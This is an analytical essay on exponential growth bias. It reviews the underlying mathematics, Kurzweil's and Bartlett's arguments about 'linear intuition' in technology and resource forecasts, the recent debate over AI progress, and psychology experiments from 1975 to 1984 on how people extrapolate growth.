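# The claim that human intuition is linear, and the research on exponential growth bias

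## Linear and exponential growth, and what counts as a bias

Exponential growth bias is the systematic tendency to underestimate how large an exponentially growing quantity will become. Psychologists have studied it since 1975, at first using short series of numbers, and economists later examined it in savings and loans. The COVID-19 epidemic prompted another wave of experiments. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, and many writers on technology after him, hold that human intuition is linear while technology grows exponentially, and they conclude that sceptics' forecasts are too low. Whether the research supports that conclusion depends on what exactly people get wrong and how their errors can be identified, and both questions require a little mathematics.

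### Adding and multiplying

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in every equal period. *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, the opening chapter of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth* by Donella Meadows and colleagues, describes a miser who hides $10 under the mattress each year. The hoard grows by $10 a year whether it already holds $50 or $5,000. A quantity grows exponentially when it is multiplied by the same factor in every equal period. If the miser invests $100 at 7 percent, the first year adds $7.00, the second $7.49 and the third $8.01, because the interest also earns interest. The growth rate, here 7 percent, is the gain in one period as a share of the amount at the start of that period.

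Now let a quantity start at 1, and write r for its growth rate and t for the time that passes. Someone who takes today's pace of increase and holds it fixed will forecast

1 + rt

which is linear extrapolation (bankers know it as simple interest). If the gains instead join the total at every instant and start growing themselves, the quantity reaches

e^(rt)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. Interest that arrives once a year follows the same curve with a slightly smaller r: 7 percent paid yearly corresponds to an r of 0.068, and 26 percent added daily to an r of 0.231. The advantage of writing it this way is that everything depends on one number, the product rt.

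| rt | Linear, 1 + rt | Exponential, e^(rt) | Linear as a share of exponential | Time needed at 7 percent a year | Time needed at 26 percent a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.105 | 99.5% | 1.5 years | 10 hours |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 91% | 7 years | 2 days |
| 1 | 2 | 2.72 | 74% | 15 years | 4 days |
| 3 | 4 | 20.1 | 20% | 44 years | 13 days |
| 5 | 6 | 148 | 4% | 74 years | 22 days |

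Writing the exponential as a sum shows the reason for the pattern: e^(rt) = 1 + rt + (rt)²/2 + (rt)³/6 + ⋯. A linear forecast keeps only the first two terms. When rt is 0.1, the largest term it leaves out is 0.005, which hardly anyone would notice. When rt is 5, that same term is 12.5, more than twice the entire linear forecast, and the next few terms are larger still.

A straight line approximates exponential growth well while rt, the growth rate multiplied by time, is small. For savings growing at 7 percent a year, it stays within 10 percent of the true value for about seven years. For an epidemic growing at 26 percent a day, it stays that accurate for only about two days. The same linear reasoning that works for most household planning can therefore fail within a week when the growth rate is high enough.

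People often find doubling time, the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, easier to picture than a growth rate. It equals 0.693/r, where r is the continuous growth rate. *The Limits to Growth* gives a rule of thumb based on this formula, which is to divide 70 by the growth rate in percent. By this rule, a sum doubles in 10 years at 7 percent a year and in 700 years at 0.1 percent. The rule is less accurate at high rates (for growth of 26 percent a day, it gives 2.7 days instead of 3.0), but it lets people count doublings instead of calculating a power. For example, a quantity that doubles every three days doubles ten times in thirty days, which multiplies it by 1,024.

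Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiples, rather than equal amounts as on an ordinary axis, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth therefore appears on a logarithmic axis as a straight line, with a slope that depends on the growth rate, while linear growth appears as a curve that gradually flattens. This matters to the debate about linear intuition because a person who extends past data with a ruler makes a linear forecast if the axis is ordinary and an exponential forecast if it is logarithmic.

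Growth can speed up without being exponential. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law*, contrast the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 with the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25. Each increase in the squares is larger than the last, but their growth rate falls from 300 percent to 125, 78 and then 56. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any series of that kind, though it can trail at first. Growth can also be faster than exponential. According to figures in *The Nature of Exponential Growth*, world population was growing at about 0.3 percent a year in 1650 and at 2.1 percent in 1970, so the growth rate itself had risen.

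In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) describe the belief that growth must be either linear or exponential as a popular misconception, and they connect it with the use of "linear thinker" as an insult. Another misconception they list is that exponential growth is always fast. A quantity that doubles every 700 years is growing exponentially, but too slowly for anyone watching it to notice.

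### The chessboard and the lily pond

An old story about chess illustrates exponential growth. In his *Biographical Dictionary*, the thirteenth-century biographer Ibn Khallikan tells how Sissah, the inventor of the game, asked the king of India for one grain of wheat on the first square of a chessboard, two on the second, and so on, doubling up to the sixty-fourth. The king reproached Sissah for asking so little, but his officials reported that all the wheat in the world would not be enough. The total is 2^64 − 1 grains, about 18 billion billion.

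Ibn Khallikan doubted this too, until an accountant in Alexandria worked it out on paper. The accountant's method never requires imagining a number much larger than a hundred thousand or so. The sixteenth square holds 32,768 grains, which the accountant called a pint. The pints double until they make bushels, and the bushels double until they fill a corn store at the fortieth square. By the fiftieth square there are 1,024 stores, which count as a city. The last square then needs 16,384 cities full of wheat.

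The other story is a French children's riddle that *The Limits to Growth* made widely known. A lily in a pond doubles in size every day and would cover the whole pond in 30 days. Its owner decides to cut it back when it covers half the pond, which happens on day 29 and leaves one day to act. On day 25, the plant covers only about 3 percent of the water. A 48-day version of the riddle has since become part of a standard psychological test of whether people check their first thought. Teichman and Zamir note that the answer that comes to mind is 24, but the correct answer is 47.

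The king misjudges how much there will be, and the pond's owner misjudges how late the warning will come. Both problems are easier than real forecasting because the stories state the doubling rule and guarantee that the doubling continues (the lily grows "unchecked"). A real forecaster has to infer the rule from observations and judge whether it will still hold. Even in the pond story, the doubling can't continue through day 31, because the lily would need to cover two ponds.

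### Three errors under one name

The most common definition of exponential growth bias, from the economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman, is "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, use it to decide which studies to include in their review of the research on epidemics. This definition includes an explanation of the bias, that people replace the curve with a line. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, use a weaker definition, under which a person shows the bias by underestimating the quantity at a given date or overestimating the time needed to reach a given quantity. The weaker definition is safer to work with because people's answers can be far too low without falling on a straight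 line.

Calling an answer biased requires comparing it with a normative value, the answer an experimenter counts as correct. The source and reliability of this value differ among three errors that are often all called exponential growth bias.

A person makes a calculation error when they know the growth rule but work out its result incorrectly. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele told Swiss university students outside mathematical and technical fields that 974 people in a country had an infection and that the number was growing by 26 percent a day. They asked the students to estimate by intuition, without a calculator, how many people would have it in 30 days. The correct answer is about one million, but the median answer was 15,000, and 90 percent of the students answered too low. Another group read about the same epidemic, with the growth described as doubling every three days, and their median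 answer was 256,000.

(Linear extrapolation would give about 8,600 here. So the median student in the 26 percent group went above the straight line, while remaining hopelessly far below the exponential. This is the sort of case for which the weaker definition is useful.)

The correct answer in this experiment is a matter of arithmetic, because the question fixes the starting number, the rate and the period. The size of the bias is less certain, because it varies with the question. When Schonger and Sele gave another group the same 26 percent growth rate and asked how long it would take to reach a million cases, the median answer was 30 days, which is correct, and 42 percent of the students showed the bias.

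A recognition error occurs earlier, when a person sees only the data, as a list of numbers or a curve, and fails to notice that they grow exponentially. *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes the typical form during the epidemic, in which people assumed that infections rise by a constant amount in each interval. Schonger and Sele treat recognition as a separate step that has to succeed before people can think of correcting their intuition.

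The normative value is less secure in this case, because a few numbers never determine how a series continues. After 1, 2, 4, the next number is 8 if the series doubles and 7 if the steps grow by one each time. An experimenter who has doubling in mind will score 7 as an underestimate, and the participant might reasonably object. Teichman and Zamir report that Hanjo Hamann has raised this kind of objection to the 1975 experiment that founded the field, though they think the large body of later work survives it. The problem shrinks when the series is long and its context plainly suggests compounding, but it does not vanish, because the participant still has to infer the rule partly from the context.

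A continuation error is a mistake about whether growth will actually continue, which a person can make even after recognising exponential growth and calculating it correctly. *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures* (Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar, 2020) comes close to measuring this. The researchers showed online participants three weekly counts of real COVID-19 cases from an unnamed country and asked them to predict the next two, which the researchers already knew. They state that their design does not test whether people can "do the math". Their score for the fourth week divides the amount by which a prediction fell short by the actual growth since the third week. If cases went from 200 to 1,000 and a participant predicted 600, the score is 0.5. A correct prediction scores 0, and a prediction of no growth scores 1.

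The normative value here is a historical fact, so it measures only whether the prediction came true. A participant who expected a lockdown to slow the spread, but was a week too early, gets the same score as one who cannot compound. In a week when the spread did slow, both might have scored well. A person can therefore forecast accurately with a poor grasp of exponential growth, or badly with a perfect one, so experiments on calculation cannot by themselves show that a low forecast about the real world is mistaken.

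The difficulty gets worse when the forecast date is still in the future, because there is no actual figure to compare with. People who call such a forecast biased are usually comparing it with an exponential extrapolation, which is itself a forecast. *The Limits to Growth* gives a linear estimate that the chromium reserves known in about 1970 would last 420 years at the current rate of use. Consumption was growing by 2.6 percent a year, and if that continued, the reserves would last 95 years. In the book's computer model, prices rose as the ore ran short, so users economised and switched to other metals, and a resource like chromium lasted about 125 years. The 420-year estimate leaves out growth that was plainly happening, while the 125-year estimate exceeds the exponential one only because the model includes a reason for growth to slow, so it would be odd to call both the same bias.

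Real growth often changes course. An epidemic runs out of people to infect, and a quantity that grows exponentially at first may level off along an S-shaped logistic curve. Teichman and Zamir point out that scholars frequently dispute whether a given process is exponential at all. One of their examples is technological progress, which one author they cite describes as following a power law, a slower kind of growth.

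*The Nature of Exponential Growth* extends the economic growth rates of the 1960s to the year 2000, which makes Japan more than twice as rich per person as the United States, and comments that most people "intuitively and correctly reject" such results. It adds that anyone who rejects them must specify which of the underlying factors will change, by how much, and when. This is a reasonable but demanding requirement. The chapter also states that the extrapolation assumes nothing in the system will change, and a forecaster who relies on that assumption should justify it too.

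## The argument from linear intuition, from Kurzweil to today's AI debate

The best-known version of the claim that people think linearly comes from Ray Kurzweil's online essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), much of which he repeated in the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Kurzweil writes that people who hold the "intuitive linear view" of technological history assume that "the current rate of progress will continue for future periods", so they expect the next fifty years to bring fifty years' worth of change at today's pace. He recommends the "historical exponential view", which holds that the pace itself has been multiplying for as long as technology has existed and will keep doing so. He considers ignoring this acceleration the most important mistake forecasters make, and reports that almost everyone he meets holds the linear view.

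In Kurzweil's account, people a thousand years ago expected the future to resemble the past, and they were nearly right, because exponential growth was then too slow to notice. Today everyone expects progress, but linear thinkers expect it at a steady rate. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, Kurzweil adds that people readily agree that technical change is accelerating but then leave the acceleration out of their forecasts.

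He gives a mathematical reason for this and a psychological one. The mathematical reason is that a short piece of an exponential curve looks straight. If the pace of progress doubles every ten years, the coming year brings about 1.04 years' worth of progress at today's pace, and nobody would notice the extra 0.04. The coming decade brings 14.4 years' worth, which is easier to notice, but people can still miss the acceleration for the psychological reason. They get used to a faster pace, and recent experience dominates their memories, so even those who have lived through decades of acceleration expect change to continue at the rate they last experienced.

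Growth is also easy to miss when it starts small. In the 1980s the Internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public didn't notice. People noticed a decade later, when it grew from 20 million to 80 million in the same amount of time. Kurzweil calls the point where a trend becomes noticeable the "knee of the curve". A technology reaches it when it has grown big enough for people to care about, but its growth rate doesn't change there. The Internet quadrupled in both periods, so its curve would be equally steep in both on a logarithmic axis.

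Later writers often add an evolutionary explanation. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, opens *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (2026) with "We evolved for a linear world". A two-hour walk covers twice the distance of a one-hour walk, and Suleyman argues that this linear intuition worked on the savannah but fails "catastrophically" for AI. The example shows why linear prediction would be useful for walking, but it is a weaker explanation of how people forecast other things. Our ancestors also lived with things that multiply, such as fires, infections and herds, and the example is not evidence that they predicted those linearly.

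Kurzweil's favourite example is the Human Genome Project, the effort begun in 1990 to read all of human DNA in fifteen years. As he tells it in the book, biochemists had just spent a year reading one ten-thousandth of the genome. At that speed the job would take 10,000 years. If the speed instead doubles every year, the project has read 2^n − 1 ten-thousandths after n years, which is about a tenth of the genome after ten years and all of it during the fourteenth. According to the Long Now Foundation's *Kurzweil's Law* (2005), a summary of one of his talks, the sceptics thought at year ten that events were proving them right. Their confidence is understandable, because by this calculation nine-tenths of the work would still have been left with two-thirds of the time gone. The project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

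### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of about 2000. It depends on his estimate that the pace doubles every ten years. Call today's pace 1, meaning one year of progress per calendar year. After t years the pace is e^(rt), where r is 0.0693, and the progress made over T calendar years is the area under that curve:

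P = (e^(rT) − 1)/r

Over a century the pace doubles ten times, so e^(rT) is 1,024 and P is about 14,800 years. Rearranging the formula gives the calendar time needed for S years' worth of progress:

T = ln(1 + rS)/r

where ln is the natural logarithm. The first hundred years' worth takes about 30 calendar years. Kurzweil's own figures are 20,000 and 25.

The most likely explanation for the gap is that Kurzweil counts each whole decade at the pace it reaches by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the third 80, and the century adds up to 20,460. The total reaches 100 years of progress at year 25, after 20, 40 and half of 80. The same method gives 10,220 for ninety years, close to the 10,000 in the Long Now Foundation's summary. This method overstates the total because it applies each decade's final pace from the decade's start. Using the opening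 pace instead understates it, giving 10,230 years of progress for the century and taking about 34 years to reach the first 100. The explanation doesn't fit Kurzweil's claim that twenty years of progress will take fourteen years and the next twenty only seven, where the formula gives 12.5 and 6.6. The 2001 essay adds that the acceleration is itself speeding up, which would raise the century's total further.

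The discrepancy matters less than it seems to, because a tiny change in the doubling time has the same effect.

| Time for the pace to double | Progress in 100 calendar years | Calendar time for the first 100 years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5 years | 20,200 years | 29 years |
| 10 years | 14,800 years | 30 years |
| 15 years | 2,200 years | 37 years |
| 20 years | 890 years | 43 years |
| 30 years | 390 years | 52 years |
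| Never (constant pace) | 100 years | 100 years |

Someone who thinks the pace of progress doubles every twenty years also takes an exponential view of history, but expects about one-seventeenth as much progress this century as someone who thinks it doubles every ten. So most of the enormous number comes from the estimated doubling time, and only a little from choosing an exponential view over a linear one. That estimate is also hard to check because a "year of progress" can't be counted directly, as transistors can. Kurzweil infers it from how quickly one fundamental technical approach replaces another.

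### Four premises and a conclusion

Kurzweil uses this arithmetic to challenge other people's forecasts. In both the essay and the book, he describes a debate in which a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanoengineered devices were a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate at the current rate of progress, but that the work would take only 25 calendar years because progress was accelerating.

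Replies of this kind rest on an argument with four premises:

1. Intuitive forecasts are linear.
2. The quantity in question grows exponentially.
3. It will go on growing exponentially over the period of the forecast.
4. The critic's lower forecast comes from linear intuition.

Therefore, we should discount the critic's forecast and accept the exponential one.

If a quantity grows exponentially and will keep doing so, the exponential forecast follows without any claim about psychology. Claims about linear intuition instead give a reason to ignore the forecast's critics, by tracing their belief to an unreliable cause. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. But a critic with bad reasons may still be right, and discrediting one forecast doesn't establish another, so accepting the exponential forecast still requires evidence about the growth itself.

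Kurzweil offers a good deal of evidence that computing has grown exponentially. His 2001 essay plots the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by the time he was writing. He also gives a simple model, in which V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W then grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which is exponential growth. If spending on computers also rises exponentially, the growth rate increases.

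Kurzweil considers it conservative to make V merely proportional to W, because independent innovations multiply one another's effects. But the model also assumes that doubling computing power doubles the rate at which useful knowledge accumulates. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and this rate is proportional only to the square root of computing power, then knowledge grows with the square of time, which is accelerating but not exponential growth. The equations don't establish which assumption is true, so the premise has to be supported by historical data.

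Kurzweil expects exponential growth in computing to continue, but he doesn't expect any single method to improve forever. His 2001 essay predicts that transistors will stop shrinking by 2019. In his account, each method follows an S-shaped curve, and when it nears its limit, engineers turn to another, so the successive S-curves add up to a continuing exponential. Kurzweil (2020), in *15 year anniversary of the book the Singularity Is Near*, gives the example of vacuum tubes. Engineers shrank them through the 1950s until the tubes could no longer maintain the vacuum, but by about 1960 transistors already had a niche in portable radios. By his count, computing has moved to a new method at least four times.

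Kurzweil also answers the objection that growth runs out of resources, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He argues that technological growth draws on the tools provided by the previous generation of technology and on human ingenuity under changing market conditions, and he considers both "relatively unbounded". He accepts that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but doesn't expect computing to approach that limit this century. Four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next are evidence about computing, but weaker evidence about medicine or transport, where someone would have to show that a successor has been ready each time. Kurzweil covers those fields mainly by classing all technology as an evolutionary process.

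The claim about the individual critic fits Kurzweil's own examples less well than he suggests. In the 2001 essay, critics of the genome project predict that it would take thousands of years, which is roughly what linear extrapolation gives. In the 2005 book, the biochemists allow for "reasonable anticipated advances" and arrive at a century or more. Finishing in a century would have required working a hundred times faster on average than in 1990, which the formula above gives if speed doubled about every eleven years. Their forecast was badly wrong, but it may have been an exponential forecast with too low a growth rate. Similarly, if the Nobel laureate's estimate of a hundred years already allowed for better tools, cutting it to 25 counts the acceleration twice.

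Kurzweil himself names other causes of low forecasts. One is "scientist's pessimism", in which researchers are so immersed in the difficulties of a current problem that they lose sight of where their field is heading. Another is professional training, which teaches scientists to speak cautiously and rarely speculate beyond the current generation of work. In the Academy of Achievement interview, he says that people who expect ordinary progress either assume the acceleration will stop or don't think about it. Those who haven't thought about it may well be extrapolating in a straight line, but those who expect it to stop disagree with Kurzweil about the future of technology, and deserve an answer on that point.

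Kurzweil can give such answers. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten. His formula turns fifty years of progress into about 22 calendar years, so he must have had other grounds for his much lower estimate. He pointed out that researchers had already produced the effect in mice by blocking a gene that controls fat storage, and that companies were developing drugs for humans. Watson could have checked those facts and disputed the estimate without either of them mentioning intuition.

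Blaming a low forecast on linear thinking is much easier than verifying that linear thinking produced it, because the number alone does not show how the forecaster reached it. Econlib (2005) predicted that Kurzweil would find one relatively modest economic forecast "ludicrously pessimistic" and attribute it to intuitive linear thinking. But an economist who expects output to grow by 2 percent a year is already forecasting exponential growth, with output doubling every 35 years.

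### Bartlett's opposite conclusion

Decades before Kurzweil's essay, the physicist Albert Bartlett of the University of Colorado blamed the same weakness for nearly the opposite mistake. In *Exponential Recollections*, Bartlett dates the first version of his lecture on growth to September 1969, when he gave it to a society of pre-medical students. He gave it for the 1,500th time a little over 34 years later. The lecture changed over the years, and a version from about 2004, *Arithmetic, Population and Energy*, begins with his famous claim that humanity's "greatest shortcoming" is "our inability to understand the exponential function". Bartlett wanted audiences to conclude that growth in population and resource use cannot continue unchecked, according to a summary by the University of Colorado Boulder (2005).

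Bartlett extends a modest growth rate until the result becomes absurd. World population was growing at 1.3 percent a year. At that rate, there would be one person for every square metre of dry land in 780 years, and in 2,400 years the people would weigh as much as the Earth. Neither can happen, so population growth will stop. In his version of the lily pond, bacteria double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. If they find three more bottles, they gain only two minutes.

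Bartlett's treatment of coal uses the same mathematics as Kurzweil's treatment of progress, in which a century of progress arrives in three decades. American reserves would last roughly 240 to 500 years at a constant rate of mining, depending on how much coal is recoverable. But production had grown by 2.86 percent a year over two decades, and if that continued, the coal would last between 72 and 94 years. The formula is again T = ln(1 + rS)/r, where S is now the number of years the coal would last at today's rate of use.

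Bartlett and Kurzweil both hold that people fail to grasp exponential growth, and both start from quantities that had been growing exponentially. They disagree about whether the growth can continue. Bartlett thinks it can't on a finite planet, and warns his audience against "technological optimists" who trust science to remove every limit. Kurzweil expects new methods to keep getting around the limits. Since both men already understand compounding, the supposed defect in human intuition doesn't explain their disagreement or support either conclusion.

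In one of Bartlett's own examples, people extrapolated exponentially and predicted too much growth. American electricity use had doubled every ten to twelve years, and he describes an industry that expected this to continue. The growth then stopped, though Bartlett says this was not because anyone understood the arithmetic. His own reasoning also has a gap. It shows that growth must end but not when, which anyone planning for the next twenty years would need to know. To estimate when world oil production would peak, he had to fit a separate bell-shaped curve. It put the peak in 2004 if the Earth held 2,000 billion barrels of recoverable oil, in 2019 if it held 3,000 billion, and in 2030 if it held 4,000 billion.

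### From Singularity University to the AI companies

Kurzweil's version has spread much further than Bartlett's in discussions of technology. In 2008 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which taught executives about what it called exponential technologies. Diamandis liked to illustrate the idea by saying that thirty steps of one metre take you thirty metres, while thirty doublings of a metre take you about 26 times around the Earth. The comparison conveys the claim about intuition very well, but it doesn't explain how to tell which technologies behave like the doubling steps, or for how long.

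In 2015 Tim Urban brought the argument to a large general readership with *The AI Revolution*, an essay on the blog Wait But Why. Urban repeats Kurzweil's point that a small slice of an exponential curve looks straight. He also adopts Kurzweil's idea that progress moves in S-curves, so someone who judges by the last few years may be looking at an unusually slow or fast period. The essay relies heavily on Kurzweil for the claim that the overall acceleration will continue.

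People who build AI systems revived the argument in the AI debate of 2025 and 2026. Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who had worked on the game-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind, published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, he compared talk of an AI "bubble" to the early weeks of COVID-19, when politicians and journalists discounted a pandemic whose scale was "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends". He supported the claim of exponential growth with results from several evaluations of AI models, which makes his case much stronger than an appeal to intuition alone.

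The comparison with COVID-19 is less convincing as an explanation of where the critics go wrong. People who call AI a bubble may be talking about share prices. Kurzweil noted that Internet use grew smoothly through the boom and bust around 2000, while investors who had recognised the exponential made what he calls the converse error, expecting far more from it than it could deliver. So a person can believe in both a bubble and exponential growth. The pandemic is also an awkward model for continued growth, since epidemics slow down.

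Suleyman writes that the amount of computation used to train leading AI models has risen from about 10^14 operations in 2010 to over 10^26, a trillionfold increase. (He calls this training data, but the unit measures computation.) That is about forty doublings in sixteen years, or one every five months. *Mustafa Suleyman: AI Development Won't Hit a Wall Anytime Soon* reports that he expects another thousandfold increase by the end of 2028 in "effective compute", a measure that usually counts more efficient software as well as more hardware. His forecast therefore doesn't track quite the same quantity as the past trend, and both measure what goes into AI systems, not how quickly their abilities grow as a result. The article also reports his view that the sceptics who keep predicting a wall understand the individual constraints well enough but are wrong anyway. His opening remarks about the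 savannah suggest that he blames linear intuition, but sceptics who understand the constraints are presumably relying on more than intuition.

A common reply to all of these writers is that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve). Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* concedes that this is technically true but mocks it as an answer to a forecast about AI. The mockery is fair when the sceptic has nothing to add, because the curve may pass the level in dispute before it flattens. To rebut a particular forecast, a sceptic has to give some reason to expect the flattening before that point, and the forecaster likewise has to give some reason to expect the growth to last.

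Some sceptics do give reasons. *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reanalyses data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete by how long a skilled person would need for them. METR had found exponential growth since 2019. The paper fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to the data and concludes that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. METR's measure stood at about one hour in March 2025 and has kept rising since, which counts against an early ceiling. But even if the paper puts the ceiling far too low, its forecast comes from fitting a curve to data rather than from unaided linear intuition.

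## The first experiments, 1975 to 1984

Experiments on the first premise, that intuitive forecasts are linear, began a quarter of a century before Kurzweil's essay. The Dutch psychologist Willem Wagenaar and S. D. Sagaria published the earliest well-known one, *Misperception of exponential growth*, in 1975. Wagenaar and a few colleagues varied the task over the next several years. Researchers still cite this small body of work, although Hanjo Hamann has since found serious faults in the 1975 study.

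### A pollution index

Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people an index of pollution for five successive years: 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. They asked for an intuitive estimate, not a calculation, of the index five years later. The figures are the first five powers of e, rounded to whole numbers, so the index grows by a factor of about 2.72 each year and its tenth value is e^10, or about 22,026. Ninety percent of the participants gave less than half that value.

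Most participants' estimates were probably far below half the normative value. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (Timmers and Wagenaar, 1977) summarises the earlier answers by the share of the growth rate that people seemed to take into account. For most participants, this was about a fifth when they saw numbers and only a twenty-fifth when they saw a graph. Someone who uses a fifth of the growth rate treats the pollution index as growing by 22 percent a year instead of 172 percent, and arrives at about 400. Participants also differed in how readily they named large numbers, and a slightly greater readiness raises the answer to about 650. A typical answer was therefore perhaps 2 or 3 percent of the normative value.

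Experience with growth processes led people to give higher answers, but mostly through that same readiness to name large numbers. Experienced people were not much better at telling fast growth from slow.

The pollution question is extreme. Its growth rate r is 1 a year, so rt is 5 for a five-year forecast. Savings at 7 percent would take 74 years to compound as much. People who do this badly on the question might still estimate their savings ten years from now reasonably well.

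### Turning the series round

Timmers and Wagenaar wanted to present growth in a way ordinary people could understand. They drew on a finding by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman that people estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 much better than 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The first few steps of the descending version produce large numbers, which lead people to expect a large result. A falling exponential series might help in a similar way, because most of the change happens in the first few values.

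Many kinds of growth have a falling counterpart. When population rises, the land available per person falls. When crime rises, the average time between crimes falls, and when prices rise, the amount of petrol a dollar buys falls. The pollution index in reverse gives 22,026, 8,103, 2,981, 1,097 and 403, and five years later it reaches 3. Timmers and Wagenaar remark that many readers will find this 3 much easier to believe than the 22,026.

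They tested the idea on 35 students in Utrecht. Each student worked through a booklet of 21 falling series, with 30 seconds for each and an instruction not to use formal mathematics. One group predicted the value for 1980 from the values for 1971 to 1975. The other group saw a target level and predicted when the series would reach it.

In the group that predicted values, the best quarter of the students answered roughly in line with the norm, which hardly anyone had managed with rising series. The rest still underestimated the decline. For example, when a series falls from 625,000 to about 11,400 by 1975, the correct value for 1980 is 77. The curves that Timmers and Wagenaar fitted to the answers imply about 110 for a student at the edge of the best quarter, 360 for the median student and 1,900 for one at the edge of the worst quarter. The median student's error is a factor of almost five,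 much smaller than the factor of 34 or more for the rising pollution index.

The group that named a date did even better, and at least three-quarters of its answers were 1982 or earlier. But Timmers and Wagenaar had set every target so that the correct answer was 1980. A student who answered "around 1980" to all 21 problems would have scored well without judging any growth rate, so this result deserves less weight than the predicted values.

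In a second experiment, Timmers and Wagenaar drew one rising and one falling exponential curve on the same graph, left both unfinished, and asked 27 students which would reach the edge of the frame first. In all 72 graphs the two curves would have reached it at the same moment, so an unbiased judge would have picked each about half the time. The students picked the falling curve in 67 percent of their judgements. For the steepest pair they picked it 51 times out of 54, while the shallowest pairs produced no consistent preference. Half of the graphs were upside-down copies of the others, and the results hardly differed, which rules out a simple preference for upward or downward lines.

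The steepest pair also shows the source of the difficulty. Where the drawing stopped, the falling curve had covered about 95 percent of its distance to the edge, but the rising curve had covered only about 9 percent. A rising exponential curve makes nearly all of its climb at the end, in the part the forecaster hasn't seen yet.

Timmers and Wagenaar compare the rising series to a weightlifting test in which everyone has to lift 1,000 kilograms. Everyone fails, so the test can't be used to distinguish strong people from weak ones, whereas a test with 100 kilograms could. By this analogy, the 1975 task was too hard to show real differences in how well people judge growth.

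That seems right, but falling series also differ from rising ones in ways unrelated to the perception of growth. The answer must lie between zero and the last value shown, which limits the range of possible guesses. A student may also well believe that an index could fall to 3 but doubt that one could reach 22,026. The experiment with numbers therefore can't show whether students saw the growth better or found the answer more believable. This objection applies less to the graphs, because the students never had to name or accept an enormous number.

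### More observations, lower answers

In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers found that people recognised exponential growth less easily when they saw more data points. They showed the stretch from 3 to 148 as three values (3, 20, 148), as the original five, or as seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). All three series describe the same curve, and the longer ones only sample it more often.

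The participants were 128 psychology students in Leiden, tested in seven classroom groups. They had 20 seconds for each problem. Every student answered four problems of this kind, some with much steeper growth, mixed with twelve filler problems. In the groups told that the observations covered five years, students who saw three values gave answers about three times as high as students who saw seven.

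The experiment also tested a rival account by the psychologist Gregory Jones, who had proposed that people extrapolate by fitting a polynomial, a curve built from powers of time such as squares and cubes. If people fit the simplest polynomial that passes through all the values, more values should lead to higher answers. The table compares that prediction with typical answers for the series ending in 148, calculated from the lines that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted to their data.

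| Values shown | Typical answer | Simplest polynomial through the values | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 780 | 737 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 440 | 2,625 | 8,100 |
| 7 | 320 | 4,035 | 8,100 |

The answers fall as the polynomial's prediction rises. Wagenaar and Timmers suggest that people judge growth from a few differences between neighbouring values. When the same stretch is divided into more steps, each difference is smaller and the growth looks slower. Students who saw only three values felt that the answer would be large, but they were no more sensitive to how steep the growth was.

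The statistical evidence for this finding is weaker than it looks in the table. The comparison that varied only the number of values narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance. When the number of years also rose, the difference was in the same direction but just missed the threshold. The result became clearly significant when Wagenaar and Timmers pooled all the groups who had seen the same numbers. They also report seeing the effect earlier, when they presented growth without numbers. Their work of that kind includes *The pond-and-duckweed problem* (1979), three experiments in which people judged the spread of duckweed over a pond. Seeing the effect without numbers suggests that unease with large numerals is not the whole explanation, though the same two researchers were confirming their own result.

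Earlier experiments had also varied how people make the forecast. Some participants estimated only the final year, and others estimated every year up to it. Estimating year by year did not improve the forecasts. People multiplied by the same factor at each step, and the factor was too small. This makes it unlikely that they understood the growth and only made mistakes in a long calculation.

### Prices at 70 percent inflation

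In all these experiments, participants had to work out the kind of growth from the numbers. Gideon Keren removed that step in 1983 by stating the rate. *Perception of inflation* (Jones, 1984) describes one of the problems. An object had cost $0.61, $1.04, $1.76 and $3.00 in the last four years, and participants were told that the inflation rate was 70 percent. They had to predict the price 13 years later if inflation stayed the same. The correct answer is 3 × 1.7^13, or about $2,971, but the median answer was $20.70.

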